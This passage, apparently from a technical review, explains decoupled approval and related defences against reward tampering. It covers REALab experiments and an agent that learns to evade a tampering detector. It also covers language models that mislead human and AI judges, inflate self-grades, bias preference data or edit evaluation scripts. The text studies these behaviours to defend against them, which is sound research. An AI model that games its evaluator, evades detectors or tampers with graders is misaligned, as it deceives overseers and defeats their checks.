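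How long the corruption lasts depends on which block the agent moves. The program repositions the offset block whenever it sends a score, so moving that block corrupts only one reading. But the program always measures from the base block's original position, while the reading is taken from the block's current position. If the agent shifts the base block by 20 units, every later score in the episode is off by 20. Moving the offset block resembles a user misreporting their opinion once, while moving the base block resembles a change in the user's preferences.

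Since corruption follows from the physics, the designer does not have to list in advance the ways an agent can tamper, such as pushing a block with another object. The query travels through a register too, so an agent could in principle disturb it.

### The task and the simulated evaluator

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent moves around a large room and sees it from a first-person view. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first. The agent can do all this without touching a register.

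A neural network plays the evaluator. Uesato and colleagues first trained a Q-learning agent that received the true rewards through a secure channel. Its network estimates $Q(s,k)$, the future reward to expect after action $k$ in state $s$. The approval of a query is the amount by which this estimate exceeds the average over all actions:

$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k'} Q(s,k').$$

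In Unlock Door, this evaluator makes no attempt to recognise or punish tampering.

The simulator records both the score the evaluator sent and the score the agent received. The two normally differ only by small errors in the physics, so Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if they ever differed by more than 10. One collision with a block therefore counts as much as carrying it for a whole episode. Kumar and colleagues know of no principled way to tell active tampering from clumsiness, so they recommend comparing corruption and true return with those of a baseline agent. Here the baseline is the agent with secure rewards, which gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

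### Results in Unlock Door

The return in this table is the average true reward per episode.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval QL (Q-learning, no decoupling) | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the importance-sampling correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval PG (policy gradients, no decoupling) | 18% | 13.4 |
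| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the registers, carried them around and ignored the apples. The agents trained on approval without decoupling mostly collected apples, but they picked up or threw registers close to their route. They did not go out of their way to reach distant registers, which is what their myopic training would suggest.

Most of the fall in tampering came from switching from rewards to myopically optimised approval, which reduced the rate from 78% to 18% with policy gradients and to 26% with Q-learning. Decoupling then reduced it to 6% and 12% respectively. The baseline rate was 6%, so decoupling removed all of the excess for policy gradients and 14 of the 20 excess percentage points for Q-learning. Half of those 14 points came from the importance-sampling correction. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction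 may work less well with a neural network than with a table, which could explain why DA-QL still tampered more than the baseline.

The effect of myopic optimisation is harder to isolate. The approval agents had a different discount factor from the standard agent, but they also learned from a signal derived from secure rewards, and the policy-gradient agents used a different learning algorithm. No agent in the comparison optimised rewards myopically or approval over the long term. The effect of decoupling is much clearer, because Approval PG and DA-PG differ only in which action the agent asks about.

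Decoupling clearly improved task performance only with Q-learning, where the return rose from 9.5 to 11.9. With policy gradients, the rise of 0.3 is within the variation between training runs, which Uesato and colleagues report as less than 1 point. Tampering lowered Approval PG's return only slightly because the agent went back to collecting apples afterwards. In a task where tampering itself did damage, the same rate of tampering could be much more harmful.

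The rates also depend on where the blocks are. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between registers and apples, because when the registers were too far away, agents did not learn that they could tamper. If every opportunity to tamper lies far from the best route through a task, myopic optimisation may be enough to prevent tampering. But Uesato and colleagues argue for adding decoupling, because they expect real uses of approval to involve high-level actions, any one of which could cause tampering on an otherwise good route.

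### Training against a tampering detector

A more obvious defence is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples from standard agents and agents with secure rewards. They then trained a new agent on rewards minus a penalty proportional to the detector's estimated probability of tampering. The episode ended if that probability exceeded 0.5.

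The detector did well in advance checks. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had played no part in the detector's training. When the researchers added the penalty while training an agent with secure rewards, accidental tampering fell from 6% to 2%, and the detector never ended an episode early.

But the agent that learned from tamperable rewards while facing the detector tampered in 84% of episodes, and its mean return was only 1.2. It tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of all episodes. The standard agent moved one block into place, whereas this agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. The detector had been accurate on earlier agents' behaviour, but training then produced behaviour that it missed.

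The agent learned to evade the detector later in training than the standard agent learned to tamper, so a shorter experiment could have made the detector look successful. A developer can instead keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the finished system. This avoids training the agent directly against the detector, but a developer who keeps changing the training until the detector stops flagging the agent may still select for evasion.

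What a developer does with suspicious data may also matter. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a method that forecasts how an agent's behaviour would change if it learned from a new experience. The method discards the experience if the resulting behaviour scores worse under the agent's current estimates. In a small simulated world, discarding these experiences worked better than keeping them with a large penalty. The explanation is specific to this method, though. Penalised experiences stay in memory and discourage the bad behaviour during the forecasts too, which makes the forecasts less useful for detecting it.

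### Tests that say less about decoupling

In a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. Here decoupling made no visible difference to tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on rewards | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval QL | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval PG | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 1% | 14.1 |

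For this task, Uesato and colleagues trained the evaluator's network with a penalty for tampering, based on direct access to the true and observed rewards. Even without decoupling, Approval PG and Approval QL tampered in only 1% of episodes, which left little tampering for decoupling to remove. The result shows that accurate disapproval can be enough to prevent most tampering in some tasks, but few real evaluators would have such complete information.

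The researchers added the penalty because, without it, the network's own policy often disturbed the registers in Seek-Avoid, and agents trained on its approval did the same. Decoupling cannot correct this, since it makes an agent follow the evaluator's true preferences, and an evaluator whose preferences do not cover the registers may approve of actions that disturb them.

Decoupling had a much larger effect in the 1,000 random tabular worlds, where it raised the success rate of policy gradients from 35% to 100%. But the corruption in these worlds depended only on the state, as the proofs assume. The test confirms that the algorithm works in practice when this assumption holds, and that ordinary approval training often fails under the same conditions. It provides no evidence about corruption that depends on the query.

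REALab provides only a little more. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that its physics does not strictly satisfy the assumption, but the blocks mainly let the agent shift all scores by a constant or change the current reading. The blocks do not let it permanently raise the score of one particular action.

Two agents that learned by imitating a demonstrator show how much the form of the feedback matters. With secure feedback, both reached a return of 14.0 in Unlock Door. When they received the demonstrator's actions as numbers stored in a register, one agent's return fell to roughly half that level and the other's to roughly a quarter. Random movements often shifted the readings by a constant for a whole episode. This preserves the differences between approval scores, but it changes the number for one action into the number for another.

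### Strength of the evidence

The REALab results are averages over two training runs per agent, with different random seeds. Uesato and colleagues measured each finished agent over 5,000 episodes, which makes the rates precise for those agents. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs, except under standard training, where they varied by 20% across three runs. The gap between 18% for Approval PG and 6% for DA-PG is therefore unlikely to be noise. But an occasional failure could easily go undetected with only two runs. If a design produced a tampering agent in one training run out of five, there would be a 64% chance that neither of two runs produced one.

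Each approval agent trained for about 100 million steps and asked one question per step. A person answering one question per second without a break would need more than three years. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier approval-based systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those systems did not use decoupling, which adds noise whenever the agent tampers, so decoupled agents may need more feedback.

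The evaluator is the least realistic part of the experiment. Its network was trained on the true rewards, but a developer who needed decoupled approval would not have a secure source of those rewards. The network could also score an action the agent never took as easily as one it did, whereas a person would have to imagine the result. No human rated anything in these experiments, so they test whether the learning algorithm favours tampering when accurate approval is available, but not whether people could supply that approval.

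REALab's tasks are also easier to separate from their feedback than an assistant's work would be. An agent can collect apples without learning how the blocks work, but an assistant that gets better at predicting its user's reactions may also get better at manipulating that user. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" test. Developers should worry if a design tampers there, but it may still fail with people even if it passes.

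### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or another experimental test of decoupled approval. One obstacle is that Kumar and colleagues built REALab on an internal simulator. The tabular experiments would be much easier to repeat because they need only a short program.

Later researchers have mostly discussed the method in theory or tested related methods. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a broader approach, which calculates the effect on a sensitive part of the world as if the agent's action had come from a baseline policy. In decoupled approval, the baseline action is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

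The closest experiment is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which combined myopic optimisation with approval based on an overseer's foresight. In one variant, which the paper describes as conceptually related to decoupled approval, a frozen model continued from the agent's action and the final outcome determined the approval score. The agent had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. It learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen model's decision and raised the score. The result shows that using a separate model to produce the score is not enough if the action can influence that model. It does not refute decoupled approval, because the agent still learned from the consequences of its own action.

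*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined another of the MONA experiments, again without separating the action the agent takes from the action it queries for feedback. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses "decoupling" differently, to mean removing a model's grades of its own work from its reward.

### What to measure and compare

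A tester should record true return, observed return and corruption throughout training. If observed return rises while true return falls, the agent is exploiting its feedback. Measuring only how often an agent tampers can be misleading. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents learned to open a locked door with the help of an additional internal reward, and some had an extra action that let them tamper with that reward. All 20 training runs without the extra action solved the task, but only 4 of the 20 runs with it did. Yet late in training, the agents that could tamper used the action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random.

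*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) shows why several baselines are useful. Agents given similar internal rewards solved a locked-door task in 20 of 20 runs when they could not tamper with the reward and in 1 of 20 when they could. Agents with no internal reward solved it in 11 of 20. The reward therefore helped when it was secure and hurt when agents could tamper with it. Comparing only two of these groups would not have shown both effects.

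For decoupled approval, the most useful comparisons are these:

| Agent to train | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The same design with secure feedback | Accidental corruption, and any performance the design costs by itself |
| The same design without decoupling | The effect of decoupling |
| A standard agent trained on rewards | Whether agents can discover tampering in this environment |
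| An agent that stops learning before it can tamper | Whether the design still learns anything useful |

Uesato and colleagues did not report DA-PG with secure approval. Their secure baseline learned from rewards by Q-learning, so the difference between its return of 14.8 and DA-PG's 13.7 could come from the algorithm, the approval signal or the corruption. A comparison with an agent trained without decoupling is informative only if that agent tampers, and in Seek-Avoid it hardly did. Opryshko and colleagues included an agent that stopped learning after pretraining, and ran each experiment with 10 seeds. If a failure occurs in one run out of five, ten runs have only about an 11% chance of missing it.

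Testers should also continue training well after the scores level off, since an agent may find a way round a safeguard late. Finally, testers can use a simulator to check the assumption behind the proofs directly. They can save the state that follows an action, submit every possible query from that state and compare the corruption across queries. If it differs, the guarantee does not apply, even if the agent has not yet learned to exploit the difference.

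## Checking what kind of error the agent can cause

Even when corruption does not add the same amount to every score, decoupled approval may teach the right behaviour, depending on the form of the corruption.

In a state $s$, the agent draws the taken action $a$ and the query $k$ independently, so the average observed score of a query is

$$m(k) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}[\,c(s', k, \delta(s,k)) \mid a\,].$$

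For any corruption function, the expected DA-PG update is $\sum_k m(k)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which depends only on the differences between the average scores $m(k)$. In the two-action example, the good action has true approval 1 and the bad action has 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad action. The expected update moves the policy towards the good action by $p(1-p)$ times the good action's lead, $m(\text{good}) - m(\text{bad})$. If the lead is negative, the policy moves towards the bad action.

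In the first five rows of this table, the corruption occurs only after the agent takes the bad action.

| Corruption | Average score, good query | Average score, bad query | Lead of the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every score | $1+10p$ | $10p$ | $1$ |
| Multiplies every score by 10 | $1+9p$ | $0$ | $1+9p$ |
| Reverses the sign of every score | $1-2p$ | $0$ | $1-2p$ |
| Replaces every score with 10 | $1+9p$ | $10p$ | $1-p$ |
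| Adds 10 only to queries about the bad action | $1$ | $10p$ | $1-10p$ |
| Adds 10 to queries about the bad action, whichever action the agent took | $1$ | $10$ | $-9$ |

### Errors that treat all queries alike

A common offset leaves the lead unchanged, and a common scale factor multiplies it by the factor's mean. If that mean is positive, DA-PG learns the same behaviour as it would without corruption, only faster or slower. This would happen, for example, with a user whose irritation exaggerates both praise and criticism. An ordinary agent is more vulnerable, because it would prefer an action with true approval 0.5 to one with true approval 1 if the first multiplied its own score by 10.

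A negative mean factor reverses the ranking. When the bad action flips the sign of the scores, the mean factor is $1-2p$, which is negative when $p$ is above 0.5. An agent that starts with $p$ above 0.5 tends to learn to prefer the bad action, until nearly all its scores have the wrong sign, while one that starts below 0.5 tends to learn to avoid the bad action, which makes its feedback more reliable.

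Overwriting removes information, as the faulty sensor does in the shower example of Everitt and colleagues. Under decoupling, if the agent is in the shower, a query about baking cakes would also receive the maximum reward, so the shower gains no advantage. But the agent learns only from the steps on which it stayed out of the shower. In the two-action example, this shrinks the expected update from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p)^2$. An agent that takes the bad action half the time learns at half speed, and one that takes it 99% of the time learns at a hundredth of the speed.

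Most rating scales have a top value, which causes a milder problem. If tampering pushes all scores up against it, the gaps between good actions shrink, but the order of the actions stays the same. More generally, decoupling preserves the order under any distortion that depends only on the new state and the true score, as long as a higher true score never produces a lower observed one.

Preserving the order of the scores is enough for an agent that can adjust each action separately, but may not be for others. Suppose an agent can only mix two fixed policies. The first chooses evenly between actions with true approval 10 and 0, which average 5. The second always takes an action with true approval 4. If every score is capped at 5, the first policy averages only 2.5, and DA-PG moves towards the second. Training a neural network may involve similar trade-offs because its actions share parameters,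 so a cap can change what it learns even without reversing any two scores.

### Actions that raise only their own score

Now suppose that the bad action adds 10 only if the agent has also asked about it:

| | Query: good action | Query: bad action |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken: good action** | 1 | 0 |
| **Taken: bad action** | 1 | 10 |

A query about the good action always scores 1. A query about the bad action scores 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it averages $10p$. Training therefore favours the bad action when $p$ exceeds 0.1. The expected update raises $p$ when it is above this threshold and lowers it when it is below. With a bonus of $L$ and a true approval gap of $\Delta$, the threshold is $\Delta/L$, so a bonus of 1,000 would lower it to 0.001.

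Decoupling still helps here, because an ordinary agent would receive 10 for the bad action no matter how rarely it tried it. But unlike the original guarantee, this protection depends on where training starts.

Uesato and colleagues call actions of this kind self-aggrandising, a word Everitt and colleagues had used for corrupt states in which the agent observes too high a reward for that state. They acknowledge that such actions break their assumption, but suggest that the expected updates might still point the right way with high probability if the agent is unlikely enough to choose one at each step. They did not prove or test this and left it for future work.

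The two-action example supports the suggestion but also shows that a low starting probability needs to come with a small learning rate. Suppose an agent starts at $p = 0.05$, below the threshold. It draws the bad action for both roles about once in 400 steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such draw at the start would raise $p$ to about 0.12, and from there the expected updates favour tampering. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same draw would raise $p$ only to about 0.055.

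DA-QL, the Q-learning version, chooses the taken action at random on its first visit to a state, so $p$ starts at 0.5 in this example. Even if its table favours the good action from then on, $p$ falls below 0.1 only on the sixth visit. A developer who relies on a low $p$ would have to change this exploration schedule.

The relevant probability can also be that of a whole group of actions. An assistant might have 50 possible flattering replies, each with a probability of 1%. If each reply raised only its own score, the chance of drawing the same one twice would be tiny. But if any flattering reply made the user rate all flattery more generously, the relevant $p$ would be their combined probability, 0.5.

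A developer can remove the runaway effect by letting a separate, cautious policy choose the taken action. If that policy takes the bad action 2% of the time, queries about the bad action average 0.2, however strongly the trained policy comes to favour it. The good action's lead then stays at 0.8 throughout training. The developer must be confident that the cautious policy rarely tampers.

### Telling the cases apart

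In a simulator, a tester can build a grid of observed scores with one row for each action taken and one column for each action queried. Subtracting the true approval of each queried action leaves the corruption. If the corruption is the same across each row, it is a common offset. A scale factor makes the corruption proportional to true approval, and an overwrite makes all the observed scores in a row equal. Self-aggrandising actions produce high corruption where the action taken is also the one queried.

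The remaining possibility is that one column has a high value in every row, meaning that the query receives too much approval whatever the agent has done. With a human evaluator, a tester may have no independent measure of true approval to subtract, and then cannot detect this error, because true approval is also constant down a column. Asking the same question after different actions will reveal influence from those actions, but not from the question itself.

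### When the query persuades the evaluator

In REALab, a query was only the label of a movement, so it could not mislead anyone. In language model training, the query is usually text that the evaluator must read to score. A false but convincing reply can earn a high score whether or not the model has sent it. The last row of the first table covers this case, in which decoupling has no effect and training leads to the bad action whatever its starting probability.

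Suppose the chat model in Williams and colleagues' booking example had sent the user one reply and asked for a rating of another. If the rated reply had falsely reported a successful booking, the user would have had no more reason to doubt it than if the model had sent it.

An agent can persuade evaluators in this way without deliberately trying to deceive them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains on the reward model's scores. It reports that this training raised human approval by up to 9.4 percentage points on question answering and by 14.3 on programming, but barely improved correctness. The evaluators also accepted more wrong answers than before.

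AI evaluators have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw only the problem and the written solution, and its parameters never changed. As training continued, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

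Decoupling would not have changed the expected update in this experiment. The judge was frozen and scored each solution separately, so writing one solution could not affect the score of another. A second solution drawn from the same policy would therefore have had the same distribution of scores as the first. The same is true whenever a model's training replies go only to an evaluator with no memory.

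Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the judge more information. A second copy of the model, trained to win the argument, criticised each solution before the judge decided. Peak accuracy on unseen problems rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and accuracy no longer fell as training went on. The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer.

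Using the model under training as its own evaluator is even riskier. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines models trained to persuade a judge in arguments about court cases. The researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked the model at each stage whether they were true. A given version of the model recognised later fabrications more easily, but later versions were worse at recognising the same fabrications. An evaluator that changes along with the model may therefore become less reliable as the need for it grows.

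In the extreme case, the model writes the score itself. Africa and Ting trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward in a summarisation task, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, reached a reward of about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Scoring a second draw would not have helped, because it would have come with its own inflated grade. Rewarding measured accuracy instead removed the incentive to inflate the grade, but the average grade still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 before.

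### How a model's outputs shape its preference data

A model can also influence its training without persuading anyone of anything false. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies a weakness of RLHF, in which people usually compare replies written by the model being trained. Each comparison records which reply someone preferred but not why. If the model's better replies also tend to contain some unwanted feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

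The researchers built such a model by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good reply that mentioned AI or a worse reply that did not. They then sampled four replies to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst replies to each prompt formed a training pair. Only the preferred reply mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. The figures from a survey of human raters were similar, at 36% and 1.3%.

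Between replies with similar content, the evaluator, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the reply with the word in 77% of such comparisons. Further training on these preferences raised the share of replies that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Sampling 16 replies and keeping the one with the highest reward instead raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a tendency towards self-preservation.

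The corruption here is a bonus that the reward model gives to certain queries, whatever the policy has done. Collecting comparisons on separately drawn replies would not remove this bonus, because those replies would come from the same policy and show the same link between quality and bias.

A second experiment is even harder to describe as corruption, because each score may have been accurate. Hahm and colleagues replaced the reward model with four others that had not been trained on this model's outputs and that gave higher scores to replies without the word when the content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies still increased the bias, because the biased replies really were better. Decoupled approval is meant to make an agent follow its evaluator's preferences, and here following them is enough to increase the bias.

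Whether the bias grows depends on its link to quality. When the researchers made biased replies only slightly better than unbiased ones, choosing the best of 16 raised the bias from 11% to 33%. When they made the two kinds about equally good, the bias did not rise. Among existing remedies, two reward models designed to resist exploitation held the bias to 59% and 67%, compared with 100% under a third design, but they improved the replies much less. Another remedy, repeatedly collecting new comparisons, suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality again improved less.

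Hahm and colleagues show what RLHF does once such a link exists, but leave open whether these links arise in ordinary training. A small amount of affected data may be enough to produce the bias. When they mixed 5% of such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the bias grew about as much as with the full tampered dataset. A developer can check for the problem by comparing replies that differ only in the suspect feature, but this requires some idea of which feature to suspect.

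### Language-model agents in a simulated world

Language-model agents can also interfere with what the evaluator observes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid environments from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. Each environment has an observed reward, and the ones relevant here also have a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

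In the Tomato Watering environment, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models released in 2025 for 100 episodes each, without training them on the task.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
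| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gaps for the first three models are consistent with those models using the bucket. But the prompts did not state the goal, so the gaps do not show that the models understood the task and chose to tamper instead. In another environment, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct its goal raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

The bucket resembles an overwrite because it makes every tomato look the same. If it also made all queries score the same, decoupling would stop training from favouring the bucket. But an evaluator who sees only watered tomatoes might think more watering is pointless, which could lower the score of watering, the right action, in particular. A designer would have to check whether this happens with the real evaluator.

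Çağatan and Zhao also trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, but not on Tomato Watering. Their clearest result about feedback comes from Absent Supervisor, where the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training had not fully converged. The agent does not cause this error in the feedback, and decoupling would not correct it, because a query about the shortcut would also return no penalty whenever the supervisor was away.

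The training results also weaken the case for relying on a low starting probability. The models found locally rewarding strategies early and settled on them before discovering safer ones. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Larger models may also form an idea of what the evaluator rewards. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. A model that does this may find a self-aggrandising action much more often than random exploration would.

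### Automated graders and clean copies

An agent may be unable to persuade a program that runs tests on its code, but it can interfere with the program or its surroundings. The agent might edit the tests, replace an installed package or leave a process running that changes the result. In these cases, the agent influences its evaluation by changing the state of the computer, and decoupling can remove this kind of influence.

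A developer could sample two attempts at a task from the same starting point. The agent would carry out one in its working environment, while the grader scored the other in a clean copy that the first attempt could not reach. Damage from the first attempt would then not affect the score used for training. The clean copy must receive only the finished work of the second attempt, because if that attempt ran alongside the grader, it could tamper with its own score.

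Existing systems usually score the same attempt in a clean copy instead. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), coding agents train in one environment, and the evaluator extracts only their changes to the source code. It applies these changes in a fresh environment and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Leftover processes and edits to the old tests therefore cannot affect the score. If the new environment is completely fresh, drawing a second attempt uses more compute without any benefit. A second attempt becomes useful when something persists between attempts, such as a shared server or a cache.

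In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how much protected scoring helps. They gave agents based on two small language models machine-learning tasks with an editable evaluation script. The agents changed the evaluation in half of the episodes without being told to. The researchers counted every edit to the evaluation as attempted tampering, so the figure does not measure intent. Scoring with an untouched external copy of the evaluation code reduced successful tampering to zero and increased the median running time by roughly 25% to 31%. The researchers did not train any agents, so the study does not show what agents would learn under continued pressure.

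Protected scoring did not stop a different attack, in which agents read the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen's scripted agents succeeded at this in every episode unless the researchers also blocked access to the data. Submitted work can also alter the check performed by an isolated grader, as in a case described in *BenchShield* (2026). Both errors are part of the query, and a separate attempt could contain them just as easily.

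When a developer controls the computer, ordinary access restrictions are often the simplest defence. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments in which a model could rewrite its evaluator, but notes that restricting the model's permissions would generally be easier than the paper's own remedy, which changes the model's internal representations. Decoupling is more useful when a reset is impossible, especially when the evaluator is a person who remembers the conversation.

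As of December 2026, no published work, including that of Farquhar and colleagues, appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval. A first experiment could use a chat model whose messages change a simulated user's mood, which then affects the ratings of all later replies. The researchers would need to check the proposed replies against facts hidden from the user. Otherwise, they could mistake more persuasive replies for better ones.

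## Getting approval before the consequences are seen

The simplest way to stop an action from influencing its own score is to score it before the agent takes it. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval. One step works as follows.

1. In state $s$, the agent sends the evaluator a description of the action $a$ that it proposes.
2. The evaluator scores the proposal.
3. The agent carries out the action, or does nothing if the score is too low.
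4. The learning algorithm makes the action more or less likely according to its score.

The observed feedback is now $c(s, a, \delta(s,a))$, so the corruption depends on the state before the action. Suppose an earlier step in the two-action example has already added 10 to every score. The good action then scores 11 and the bad one 10, so the good action still leads by 1. Because every proposal in that state receives the same offset, a state-dependent baseline can remove it completely, without the extra noise of decoupled approval. A self-aggrandising action also gains nothing, because the evaluator scores it before it has any effect.

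Giving approval before the action is carried out protects only the current score, so the design also needs myopic optimisation. Early approval also cannot undo lasting changes, such as a taste for flattery that the user picked up from earlier replies. The proposal itself can still mislead the evaluator, as a query can under decoupled approval.

The main drawback is that the agent has to wait for approval before each action. An evaluator who takes 20 seconds per proposal would add almost three hours to a task of 500 actions, and someone would have to be present throughout. In tasks such as driving, the agent cannot stop while a person thinks. Uesato and colleagues consider approval in advance impractical, and decoupled approval is meant to give similar protection while letting the agent keep working. Decoupled approval loses most of this advantage if the evaluator is a program that answers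 immediately.

### Judging results that nobody has seen

Both designs require the evaluator to predict what an action would lead to. An evaluator who scores a proposed action before the agent takes it can watch what follows and become a better judge, although past actions then influence the agent's future scores. Under decoupled approval, the agent usually doesn't carry out the action being evaluated, so the evaluator has less chance to learn from mistakes.

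These predictions can be badly wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using a language model as the evaluator. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the evaluator had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. They then tested both versions with 200 people, who rated them before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

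| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after outcome (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave them much worse advice.

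The users in this experiment were unusually poorly informed, because they could learn about product features only by asking the assistant, which could see a table of them. An evaluator with the same table could have caught a false claim about a television without waiting for anyone to buy it. So the experiment is strong evidence against asking uninformed people to predict results, but weaker evidence against prediction by evaluators who can check the facts.

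### Feedback on hypothetical behaviour

Another way to avoid waiting is to collect the feedback before the agent acts. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST, in which people judge simulated behaviour generated by a model of the environment.

1. The developer trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour. The model gives a probability $p(\tau)$ to any sequence of states and actions $\tau$.
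2. The program searches for sequences that maximise $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ measures how informative a label would be and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the sequence must be.
3. A person labels each step of these sequences as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and together they form a reward model. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
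5. The agent plans its actions with the environment model and the reward model.

The method uses four versions of $J$. The first favours behaviour for which the networks' predictions differ, and the second favours behaviour unlike anything labelled so far. The third favours behaviour with a high predicted reward, which lets the person catch cases where the reward model's prediction is too high. The fourth favours behaviour with a low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger.

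Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then started from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Two methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the real training environment did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers had deliberately placed the trap where those methods would rarely encounter it, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks.

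The best value of $\lambda$ also depended on the task. The navigation task required questions about positions that the agent could not reach from its starting corner, so $\lambda = 0$ worked. In a car-racing game, realistic sequences worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that users can find unrealistic ones hard to interpret.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with real people and a task much like Unlock Door. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world to provide data for the environment model, and judging hypothetical behaviour took only another 10 hours. In a version of the task with a cliff edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training, and all the falls during its training were contractors' mistakes. The ReQueST agent typically ate two of the three apples, while the standard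 agent ate all three. Even in the best case, though, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge.

Another version sent the rewards through movable blocks, as in REALab. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to fix its reward at a high level and hardly did the task. Only the ReQueST agent learned to collect apples. But the researchers had told the contractors to give negative scores near the blocks, so the experiment shows that people can teach an agent to avoid a kind of tampering they already know about. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise.

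### How MONA works

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to work even if the evaluator cannot recognise tampering. Farquhar and colleagues developed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want, and it is multi-step if the AI needs at least two actions to earn that reward.

1. The agent acts through an episode, and the developer records every state, every action and the immediate reward $r^I$ of each action.
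2. For each action, the evaluator adds an approval score $r^A$, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The evaluator must not base this estimate on what happened next.
3. The developer splits the episode into separate one-step episodes, each with the reward $r^I + r^A$.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains on these short episodes.

The agent therefore learns the policy

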